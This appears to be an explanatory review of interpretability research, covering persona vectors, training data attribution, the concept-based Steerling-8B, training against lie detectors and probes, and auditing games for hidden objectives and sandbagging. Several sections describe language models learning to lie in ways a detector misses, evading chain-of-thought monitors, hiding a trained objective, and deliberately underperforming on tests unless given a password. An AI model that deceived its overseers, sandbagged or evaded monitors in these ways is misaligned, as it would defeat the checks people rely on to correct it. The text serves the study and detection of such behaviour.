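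The earliest vectors were far from identical to the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, but two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. The early vectors could still steer the finished chat model, so later training had apparently kept the direction and changed how strongly the model expressed it. Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were broadly similar, except that most of its earlier evil vectors had almost no effect on the chat version.

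The mix of behaviors under each label also changed. In OLMo-3, cruelty for pleasure became more common among evil responses early on, and one form of sycophancy declined throughout pretraining. A researcher who tracks "the evil direction" over a whole run is therefore tracking a changing mix of behaviors. The comparison also requires researchers to name a trait in advance, so it can't reveal an unexpected one.

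### Predicting traits from training data

Persona vectors come closest to the kind of prediction that Biderman and colleagues want. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller dataset. If the responses in that dataset lie further along the sycophancy direction than the model's own responses, fine-tuning should make the model more sycophantic. Chen and colleagues tested this, and Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, summarise the result as a strong correlation between the data's position along a persona vector and the later change in behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) offers a simple explanation: fine-tuning can have much the same effect as adding a constant vector b to the activations, which amounts to steering if b is a multiple of v.

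*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, using datasets designed to give a model a preference, such as a favourite animal, without mentioning it. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in them. Wang and colleagues averaged the activations that each dataset produced in the original model, added this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions, and used its answers to forecast how it would behave after training on that dataset. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, an open language model, named the target.

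| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are good. The one for Reagan gets the direction right but misses almost all of the effect, and the one for New York City gets the direction wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added vector and reported the best result. A developer who doesn't yet know the outcome may be unable to tell which strength is best. The method takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, so it might serve as a first check, but a reassuring forecast would be weak evidence.

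Fine-tuning also changes activations in ways that have little to do with the intended trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned towards a different trait. The activations of all 24 shifted partly in the same direction, and this shared part made up about half the length of each shift. Of six groups of traits that occurred together in behaviour, only the empathy group also appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. A monitor that tracks one persona vector may therefore register the general effect of fine-tuning as a change of character.

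Developers can also add a persona vector during fine-tuning. The vector already shifts the activations towards the trait, so gradient descent changes the weights less to produce it. The developer removes the vector after training. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning on data that displayed a trait raised the trait's frequency from 4–34% to 89–100%. Adding the vector kept the models coherent but only partly suppressed the trait. It also changed how the models refused harmful requests, mostly for the better. Each result comes from a single run.

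### Which examples were responsible?

Training data attribution starts from the opposite end, with a behaviour that the model already has, and looks for the examples that produced it. The classic tool is the influence function, which estimates what would happen if someone removed one training example z and trained again. For a model trained on n examples, the loss on a test case t would change by about

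(1/n) · ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how z pulls on the weights, and ∇L(t) describes how the loss on the test case t changes as the weights change. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The formula uses the inverse of H because the same pull moves the weights further in directions where the loss is flatter.

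Suppose a model has one weight θ and a loss of ½(θ − x)² for each example x. Its best weight is then the average of the examples. If 100 examples average 3 and one of them is 6, the gradient for that example is 3 − 6 = −3 and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing it lowers the weight by 3/100 = 0.03, and the true decrease is 0.0303. With only three examples, 1, 2 and 6, the formula predicts that removing the 6 lowers the weight from 3 to 2, but the true new weight is 1.5. The estimate works well when each example has little effect on the weight.

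For a model with billions of weights, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that the loss has a single valley and that training reached the bottom, which is false for large networks. A cheaper method, TracIn, uses no Hessian and adds up products of gradients over the checkpoints of a run:

Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(t; θₜ) · ∇L(z; θₜ),

where the subscript t numbers the checkpoints and η is the step size. A positive product means that a step to improve the model on z also improved it on the test case.

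Attribution can measure two things, which Biderman and colleagues say researchers often confuse. One is how much an example affected this particular model in the training run that actually took place. The other is the example's average effect across runs that shuffle the data and train again. Examples that come late in training have more influence, so the two can differ. If the faulty mazes came in the last hour, they may largely explain why this model seeks coins, yet matter much less on average. A developer needs the first measure to investigate an accident and the second to choose data for the next model. The influence-function formula has no term for the order of the examples, so it can't distinguish early ones from late ones. Datamodels estimate the average effect directly, by training thousands of models on different parts of the data and fitting a formula to the results.

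Xiao and Aranguri tested their attributions by retraining. They studied OLMo 2, whose developers had trained it on 378,341 pairs of responses, each with one response marked as better. After this stage, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Across 100 responses to each of 120 such prompts, 7.63% were harmful. Nobody had planted this flaw, which makes the test more realistic than one on a model organism.

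For each pair of responses, the researchers subtracted the average activations of the response marked as worse from those of the response marked as better. They made a similar vector for the unwanted behaviour and ranked the pairs by how closely the two vectors aligned. Many of the top pairs were plain mistakes, in which the response marked as better complied with a harmful request. The researchers then removed the top pairs, or swapped their labels, and trained again. The table gives the resulting rates of harmful responses.

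| How they chose the pairs | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Reverse 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| A language model's toxicity ratings | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Activation vectors | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |

Activation vectors did best when the researchers made the largest changes to the data, but did worse than the gradient and toxicity rankings when they removed only 3,000 pairs. Random removal gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Reversing random pairs also lowered the rate, which suggests that part of the drop in the last column didn't depend on finding the right pairs. Still, removing 8% of the data cut the rate from 7.63% to 2.86%, which is good evidence that the removed pairs helped cause the behaviour.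 The researchers intervened on training, but only after the harm had appeared, and they had to train the model again.

Xiao and Aranguri had found the flaw without looking for it specifically. They compared a random sample of user prompts with a random sample of training pairs, grouped those with similar vectors, and read through the groups. Of the four groups they describe, two concerned harmless habits, such as putting titles in bold, and two concerned harmful requests. This kind of search can find unexpected behaviour, but only if a sampled prompt triggers it and a person recognises its importance.

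### One behaviour or the whole run?

The most convincing explanations each concern one behaviour that somebody had already identified: adding numbers, completing a repeated pattern, choosing a name, or complying with a disguised request. No published result comes close to meeting Hubinger's second level, which requires a robust account of most of the main updates and developments in training, or his fifth, which requires finding the cause of any property of the whole model.

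The local learning coefficient spans a whole training run but reduces each checkpoint to a single number. Kangaslahti and colleagues' method gives more detail, but for each direction it excludes about half the words it starts with because their loss rises along that direction. A mechanism could also appear and vanish between checkpoints, which for most of Pythia's training are 1,000 updates, or about 2 billion tokens, apart. Both methods also depend on the loss over ordinary data. A mechanism triggered only by the factors of RSA-2048 would hardly affect that loss at any point in training, so studying the run would not make it much easier to find than studying the finished weights.

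No one can yet design a training procedure that guarantees a chosen mechanism. Biderman and colleagues give an example that sounds much simpler, in which a developer wants an image generator's share of women in each profession to match employment statistics. Setting the share of women in the training images to that figure is not enough, and no current training method gives the desired result. The developer can at least measure the outcome by counting pictures, which is not possible for a goal that never shows in behaviour.

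## What happens when interpretability becomes part of training?

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for being interpretable, which makes hidden goals harder to find. One response is to train the model to compute with variables that people have already named. Another is to train an ordinary model but penalise it whenever an interpretability tool flags something unwanted.

### A model that computes with named concepts

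Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to be interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that probes and sparse autoencoders are unreliable because they explain a model that was not trained to make such explanations valid.

To build a list of concepts, they first split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, had a language model tag each one, and merged about 500 million tags into a library of more than 33,000 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the training text, which contained about 11 billion passages. To check the concept names, the researchers showed people only the words most typical of a concept. People rated the library's name for it at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had suggested and 2.72 for plausible but wrong names.

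In an ordinary language model, the final activations h go straight to an output layer, which gives each possible token y a score called a logit, ℓ_y = h · W_y, where W_y is a list of weights for that token. Steerling replaces h with a sum:

h̄ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε.

Each K is the direction of a named concept, and k is how strongly that concept is active, from 0 to 1. The U's are directions for roughly 100,000 further concepts that the model finds for itself and nobody has named. The remainder, ε, is whatever the concepts leave out. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, every logit splits exactly into the same parts:

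ℓ_y = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y.

The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time.

The training loss adds three terms to the usual one for predicting text:

L = L_text + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rest + λ₃L_overlap.

L_concept penalises the model when its concept predictions don't match the labels. A label shows only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model combines its estimates for each token, k, into the probability that the concept occurs at least once, 1 − Π(1 − k). Three tokens at 0.5 each give 0.875. L_rest trains the unnamed concepts to account for what the named ones miss, and L_overlap discourages the two groups from carrying the same information. For part of the training, the correct labels also replaced the model's estimates, which makes it harder for a concept called "sports" to also carry other information, such as a person's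 gender.

Steerling is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Madsen and colleagues chose this design because it trains the model on text with missing words. They can then estimate how much a word in a prompt mattered by comparing the output with and without it. An ordinary model isn't used to blanks in its input, so its output might reveal little about the missing word.

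### What the exact split guarantees

Suppose the maze model had this design, and its logit for turning left was 4.0, with 2.1 from named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.4 from the remainder. If "coins" contributed 0.8 of that 4.0, removing it from the sum would lower the logit by exactly 0.8. An autoencoder fitted after training doesn't guarantee this, because its features only approximate the activations. The named concepts are also the same in every training run, unlike many autoencoder features.

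Madsen and colleagues call this a "targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and don't claim that people can understand the whole model. An ordinary transformer still computes how active each concept is, so the split would show that "coins" affected the turn but not why that concept was active. The split also wouldn't rule out coin-seeking, which could work through the unnamed concepts, the remainder, or a named concept that represents more than its name suggests.

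The main measure of coverage needs some care for the same reason. After Steerling's main training, 87.6% of the total size of its logit contributions came from concepts, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. In the maze example, the same measure would be 90%, though named concepts supply only about half. The researchers could have reached 100% by removing the remainder, but they kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

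A readable design can also hide how a system works. *Transparency Trichotomy* cites an electronic circuit, designed by artificial evolution, that stopped working when an unconnected logic gate was removed. The circuit relied on physical effects that its diagram left out.

In the last third of Steerling's first training phase, its named and unnamed concepts began to overlap much more, which hadn't happened in small trial runs. About a third of the less common concepts also failed to become active when researchers added those concepts' directions to earlier layers. This is consistent with the exact split, which covers only the final step. Further training with a revised loss reduced the overlap by 19%, and separate training on added concept directions made the model respond to them better.

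### What readability costs

To measure how the concept module affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of compute. They report that the module has a small effect on how performance improves with scale, and that the penalty does not grow. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters when the rest of the model has 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling, and it would make up less than 1% in the largest models.

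This also makes the trend harder to interpret. The smallest models with the module start at a disadvantage, so improvement with scale looks faster than it otherwise would. For ordinary next-token models, the fitted curve gives a lower eventual loss with the module (1.19) than without it (1.86), but the uncertainty is large and this is unlikely to be a real benefit. It seems plausible that the performance penalty stays small at scale, but these fits are weak evidence for that.

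The researchers compared the full-size Steerling with other developers' models, and the table gives the average benchmark scores. The two columns use different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
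| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's base score is 10% below the average of the other five, and its score after tuning to follow instructions is 26% below. Developers of the other base models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, as well as different data and designs. The Guide Labs team also made mistakes unrelated to readability, such as including too little mathematics and code at first. The comparison therefore shows that a fairly readable model can be useful, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to readability.

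### Training on what a tool reports

Suppose a detector gives a score s between 0 and 1 for how strongly a model appears to seek coins. A developer can add it to the loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · s(θ),

where the weight λ sets how much the reading matters. Unless the detector is robust to training, the score can fall while the model still seeks coins.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the danger: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A detector may be accurate on models not trained against it, because coin-seeking and a high score usually go together. Training a model to lower the score rewards any change that lowers it, including changes that leave the coin-seeking in place.

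Here are three models that training might produce if a few faulty mazes reward collecting coins. The numbers are invented, and "drift" is how far the model has moved from a trusted starting model.

| Model | Task loss | Score | Total, λ = 1 | Drift | Total + 0.1 × drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks coins openly | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Seeks exits | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.2 | 1.22 |
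| Seeks coins undetected | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Without a penalty on drift, the undetected coin-seeker has the lowest total. Raising λ to 10 doesn't change this, because λ multiplies a detector score of zero. A larger λ can remove coin-seeking that the detector registers, but it can't separate two models with the same score. In this example, adding the drift penalty gives the exit-seeker the lowest total. If the trusted starting model had already been seeking coins undetected, the same penalty would have helped preserve that behaviour.

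The effect of training also depends on how the developer uses the score. If the developer computes s from the model's own activations and follows its gradient, each update pushes the weights directly towards activations that the detector classifies as clean, whether or not behaviour changes. Using the score only as a reward for finished answers removes this direct push. The developer can also run the detector on a frozen copy of the original model, so that changes in the trained model's activations can't affect the score. But the detector then measures the original model's activations on the trained model's text, so it can't detect a mechanism that leaves no trace in that text.

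*Transparency Trichotomy* predicts that gradient descent will usually put less pressure on such a measure than a deceptive model would. It recommends broad properties that are fairly easy to satisfy, because these leave less to gain from exploiting the measure.

A measure can fail this way even without training. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes an attempt to guide a robot with sparse autoencoder features, some of which were associated with success. Choosing the candidate actions with the best feature scores gave much higher scores than choosing at random, but the robot didn't succeed more often.

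### When lie detectors made models more honest

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a situation in which lying is rewarded unless someone notices. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. A reply counts as deceptive if it contradicts the facts the model was given. This kind of deception is much simpler than the strategic behaviour of a deceptive model in Hubinger's sense.

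The lie detector was a probe on the middle layer of the model, usually Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the researchers trained it on 5% of the data. They then simulated people who prefer a convincing lie to the truth. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1. The researchers labeled the higher-scoring reply in each pair "better" and trained the model on these labels.

If the detector catches a fraction p of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

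2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p.

Lying indiscriminately earns less on average than the 1 point for honesty whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. At a 57% detection rate, it earns only 0.29 points, so a model gains from lying only if it learns which lies the detector misses.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods, GRPO and DPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, a second model trained on the labels scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. In DPO, the model learns only from the fixed pairs in the dataset. The table shows results for three of the trained models on 100 questions.

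| Method | Lies the detector catches | Lies among the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of deceptive answers jumped to more than 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies, and nearly all of the deceptive answers got past it. With DPO, the share rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO samples several wordings from the model and reinforces the ones that score well, while DPO doesn't score the model's own answers.

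The other important condition was a limit on drift. GRPO maximises

R − β · D_KL(π‖π₀),

where R is the reward and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for answers, π, have moved from those of a reference model, π₀. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak limit (β below 0.05) gave about 90% undetected lies, while strengthening it brought deception down towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, the limit mattered much less. Very weak limits also made the answers formulaic.

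A more sensitive lie detector also flags more honest answers. In one comparison, increasing the share of lies caught from about 68% to 91% raised the false alarm rate on truthful answers from 0.1% to 1%. In practice, expensive reviewers would have to check these false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave suggest that accurate detectors worked because they left too few undetected lies in the data for the scoring model to learn that such lies are rewarded. The incentive to lie remained, and when the scoring model had direct access to the true rewards, the trained models generally became more deceptive with the same detector. Larger models may also learn from fewer examples, though detectors tend to work better on them. Tests on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

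The experiments used one dataset and simulated human judgements, and the starting models had already learned to be fairly honest. The detector read the original model's activations, so the experiments mainly tested whether a model learns to write lies that the detector misses. They don't show whether a detector stays accurate when training acts directly on the activations it reads.

### Probe scores against hallucination

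In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained on probe scores in a less adversarial setting. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. They trained the probes to imitate the judgements of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that used web search to check claims in sample answers.

One pair of probes located claims and estimated whether they were false. When they flagged a claim, Gemma maintained, retracted or corrected it in a separate exchange. Another pair estimated whether the retraction or correction was good. The reward was this estimate multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance. During training, the reward probes ran on the original Gemma's activations, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

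The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into an answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The corrections themselves contributed the other 13 points, with the system choosing the best of 32 attempts at each. Even the untrained model had about 31% fewer hallucinations with the same monitor and inserted corrections, so the 58% figure overstates what training on the probes achieved.

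Still, the researchers measured the improvement with Gemini's fact checks, so it wasn't only in the probes' readings. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it hadn't just become vaguer. Its scores on most standard tests hardly changed, though one general-knowledge score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In a check on one training run, the reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original model's.

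Gemini supplied both the probes' labels and the final evaluation, so any mistakes common to both would be hard to notice. The rewards were also imperfect, and one failed correction received 0.785 out of 1. The finished system mishandled 42% of the false claims it flagged. The main attraction is the lower cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimate that Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

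The reward here favoured true corrections, and nothing else in training rewarded false ones. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, by contrast, the simulated judges preferred undetected lies. Success against hallucination therefore doesn't show that the same method would work when the rest of the training rewards what the probe is meant to prevent.

### Should some tools stay out of training?

Some safety researchers call training on interpretability readings "the Most Forbidden Technique". The forum discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* gives the usual reason, that the model may learn to hide its bad thoughts from the interpretability tool. The same concern applies to chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Cundy and Gleave cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which penalising a model for plans to cheat in its chain of thought led it to write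 text that no longer alerted the monitor.

Training a model on a detector's readings also makes those readings weaker evidence. Suppose a detector gives a clean reading for 99% of honest models and 10% of dishonest ones. An honest model is then about ten times as likely as a dishonest one to get a clean reading. If training raises the rate to 99% for both, a clean reading no longer helps distinguish them.

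Supporters reply that avoiding these tools also has risks. Ordinary training on human ratings rewards answers that merely look right, so it can teach a model to mislead people. Cundy and Gleave mention an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a probe for sycophancy helped reduce it. Prasad and colleagues argue that simple probes on features the model already has may be harder to exploit than a large reward model, which can fit limited data in many ways.

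Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, wants to use interpretability throughout training. Its *intentional design* compares current training to a machine that runs without feedback, and proposes measuring what a model is learning and correcting it along the way. The forum discussion describes one method that breaks each gradient into meaningful components and lets the developer choose which to apply. A developer could leave out the component that teaches coin-seeking, without rewarding the model for a clean reading from the interpretability tool. The writer who raised this isn't sure the difference is enough. It may not be, because the remaining components could still teach coin-seeking in a form the tool doesn't recognise. A commenter in the same discussion argues that linking interpretability to reward could make some kinds of AI safer, and compares this to an innate human reward for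 compassion.

The experiments so far support neither banning training with interpretability tools completely nor doing it routinely. Cundy and Gleave recommend training with lie detectors only if the detectors catch more than 90% of relevant lies. They also recommend using training methods with little exploration, keeping the model close to an honest reference, and monitoring it separately with tools that play no part in the labelling. Withholding a tool from training preserves an independent check on whether training changed the property being measured or only the training detector's reading of it.

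The separate tool has to be substantially different from the first, because two probes trained on the same labels may miss the same lies. However, a model may learn to evade a detector only as much as training requires. Many of the deceptive answers in Cundy and Gleave's study scored just below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold could still have caught them, though with more false alarms.

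A tool can also influence training without appearing in the loss. Suppose half of all training runs produce an honest model, 45% produce a dishonest one that the withheld tool catches, and 5% produce a dishonest one that it misses. A developer who retrains until a model passes the tool's check ends up with a dishonest model about 9% of the time (5 out of 55). That is much better than 50%, but the tool can't detect any of the dishonest models that remain. If the developer also changes the training method after each failed check, the share of undetected cases could rise, because the changes depend on the tool's results.

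## Can interpretability find deception that a model is hiding?

Gradient descent pushes a model to evade a tool only if the developer trains on the tool's readings. A deceptive model could try to evade any tool, even one the developer kept out of training, because an inspection might reveal the objective it is protecting.

### Which adversary is harder?

Hubinger compares gradient descent with the model itself in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. Gradient descent has better access to the weights because it can change any of them directly, while a model can influence its own weights only through what it does during training. Gradient descent also has far more computation. By a common rule of thumb, each token takes about three times as much computation in training as in use, so training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes about three billion times as much computation as having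 it write a 10,000-token answer.

Hubinger still guesses that the model is a harder adversary than gradient descent. Gradient descent takes small steps that each lower the loss, and researchers with level 5 tools could follow what those steps do. A deceptive model may be able to plan as well as a person, or better. Hubinger suspects it could also change how it thinks in general terms, without knowing how its weights encode its thoughts. Developers might keep the details of a particular tool out of the training data, but a model trained on much of the internet will know that people inspect models.

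He compares this to people and lie detectors. He guesses that people could learn to fool any lie detector that present-day neuroscience could build, perhaps just by reasoning about how it works. The comparison is imperfect. Deception may be easier to detect in a model because researchers can read every activation, which nobody can do with a brain, but it may be harder because a model may have more control over its own thinking than a person does.

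These are guesses, and the answer probably depends on how capable the model is. A model that can't carry out a complicated plan without writing it down is a weak adversary, but gradient descent has the same access to the weights however capable the model is. Hubinger has also argued that tools don't have to catch every deceptive model if they can stop deception from developing. That would be much easier if deception develops gradually, because it would first appear in a model that isn't yet good at it.

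### How an auditing game works

Hubinger's 2021 proposal for auditing games has three roles. A judge describes how a language model should behave. An attacker secretly changes a model so that it no longer fits the description. An auditor then receives the changed model, but not its training data or the original model, and has to explain what is wrong with it. The judge grades the explanation. If the attacker trained the model on news from one side of politics, and the auditor reports only that it brings up politics too often, the grade should be fairly low.

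The auditor may run the model on any input. Hubinger preferred this rule to a ban on testing because interpretability tools then count as useful only if they find something that testing misses. The rule also forces the attacker to plant flaws that are hard to trigger.

Later games changed the rules in ways that affect what a result means. An auditor who can search the training data has a much easier task. If every model in the game has a flaw, an auditor who always reports one will never be wrong, so a game can measure false alarms only if it includes harmless models.

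### An audit for a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams audited one flawed model. The attackers, who trained the model, invented 52 flaws in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even for an omelette. The attackers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described all 52 flaws as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also exploited flaws left out of this second round of training, so it seemed to have learned a general aim to please reward models. It readily admitted this at first, so the attackers trained it not to reveal its reasons.

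The four teams, which had different levels of access to the model and its data, first investigated freely. Each team then received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams traced the behaviour to the reward-model flaws and identified the 52. They succeeded after finding the few documents about reward models, which they could read or ask Haiku about. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed.

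The fastest team used sparse autoencoders. It gave Haiku a sentence about an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features that became active, and used one of them to find the documents. This took one researcher 90 minutes. Anthropic at first thought the team had extracted knowledge Haiku was hiding. But an ordinary search of the training data for text with a similar meaning found the documents just as well, without looking inside the model.

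The autoencoders did better in another test, where they connected a behaviour to a cause that text search could not find. If an auditor searches the data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe, the search finds only other recipes. But when Haiku writes such a recipe, features about reward-model flaws are active alongside those about cooking. Researchers could switch the features about reward-model flaws on and off and confirm that they caused Haiku to add the chocolate.

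Some text-only methods also worked. Haiku rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When researchers had it write the user's side of a conversation as well as its own, it concealed less, and one of the user questions it wrote asked directly about the hidden objective. Anthropic warns against ranking the teams' methods based on a single game, and real flaws may not be traceable to a small set of documents.

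### An audit for sandbagging

Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, for instance so that a developer underestimates how dangerous a model is. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. The attackers supplied five models. Two of them did worse on some tests than they could, unless the input contained a password. To prove that the ability was still there, the attackers had to show that the password raised the score on at least one test by 10 percentage points or more. The other three models were harmless, but the attackers had given two of them odd habits to cause false alarms. One sometimes switched languages mid-reasoning.

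The auditors had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which they could also train them. They could compare each model with a small, trusted one. To win, their confidence that a model was sandbagging had to be at least 90% for both sandbaggers and at most 50% for every harmless model. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear. The table gives their final confidence for each model.

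| Model | What it was | Without training it | With training allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five harmless without looking at them would have been right for three. After the first phase, the auditors wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Their correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because they were most suspicious of its results on a reasoning test where it wasn't sandbagging. The auditors were probably a little less confident than their scores suggest, because the rules rewarded scores above 90%.

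The auditors' most instructive mistake involved Yew, a copy of the trusted model with extra layers that did nothing. They expected a model of its apparent size to be more capable, so when it repeated commands that had already failed, they took this as a sign of sandbagging.

### Which methods worked?

Reading transcripts had worked fairly well in a practice game with simpler models, but it failed here. The auditors found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers, which looked like a weaker model's genuine mistakes. An AI agent that helped read the transcripts flagged too much as suspicious. It flagged Baobab for sandbagging partly because Baobab got 49.9% of the answers right, which the agent treated as suspiciously close to half.

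The auditors relied most on trying different prompts, hoping that a sandbagger's score would jump when a prompt got it to use its full ability. But scores also rose for harmless models, even with prompts that should have made no difference, such as Bible verses. Cedar improved less than Yew.

Deception probes did better than either. To train each probe, the auditors told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, then used its activations as it read true and false statements. Cedar's scores were high on many tests at both layers they checked, and no other model showed this pattern. Taylor and colleagues later confirmed that Cedar's scores fell when it received the password. The drop was not just because Cedar then gave fewer wrong answers. The probes had therefore detected a real sign of sandbagging, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on it.

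They had some reason for this. Harmless habits of speech in Baobab, such as double negatives, set off its probe, and the auditors could see this but had no way to correct for it. Maple's scores looked high only because the auditors had compared them with too small a sample of ordinary conversations. Oak's probe didn't work at all, but the auditors discovered this in a check where they told Oak to underperform, so the probe didn't mislead them. The attackers weren't allowed to train their models against methods that read activations, so the game tested probes under fairly favourable conditions.

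The most effective method was to train the suspect model on a stronger model's correct solution to one test question, then measure how much it improved on the whole test. Cedar improved greatly on the tests where it had been sandbagging, which is how the auditors caught it. They ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking test, but Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The method also raised some harmless models' scores, including Baobab's by 10 points on a science test. Training on a different test, or training a model not to refuse requests, was much less reliable.

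Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. This is sensible for measuring abilities, but the method measures changes in behaviour and doesn't explain the model's mechanisms. It also needs correct answers to train on, which a developer looking for a hidden goal wouldn't have. After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders, new probes and adding noise to the activations. Some of these looked promising, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging.

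### What a detector's alarm is worth

Suppose a developer has a detector that flags 95% of deceptive models and only 1% of honest ones, which would be far better than anything in the sandbagging game. The developer uses it on 1,000 models, of which 10 are deceptive. On average, it flags 9.5 of the deceptive models and 9.9 of the 990 honest ones, so slightly more than half the alarms are false. If only one of the 1,000 models were deceptive, fewer than one alarm in eleven would be correct.

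The alarms are still useful. A flagged model has about a 49% chance of being deceptive, compared with 1% before the test, which justifies the extra work of a closer look. For a model that passes, the chance falls to about one in 2,000. If the developer runs a second detector with the same error rates on the 19.4 flagged models, the second detector flags about 9 deceptive models and 0.1 honest ones. These figures hold only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. A second probe that also reacts to double negatives would flag many of the same honest models.

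The developer also has to measure the detector's error rates. By the 3/n rule, a developer would have to test about 300 honest models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. The final sandbagging game had three harmless models, and the auditors accused all of them in the first phase. To be equally confident that the detector catches at least 95% of deceptive models, the developer would have to test about 60 deceptive models and catch every one, but nobody has 60 models that everyone agrees are deceptive.

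### Is there a deceptive model to test on?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this shortage of clear examples is the main obstacle to progress. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They give three reasons why examples are hard to label.

Behaviour that looks deceptive often has a simpler explanation. A stick insect deceives predators with its shape. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it let out into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Behaviour alone may not distinguish a habit like the dog's from a bluff like the poker player's, so an observer has to change the circumstances. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe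 it, the whining is probably a habit. Smith and colleagues think that earlier password-locked models from the UK AI Security Institute probably had only habits of this sort, and the same seems likely for Cedar and Oak.

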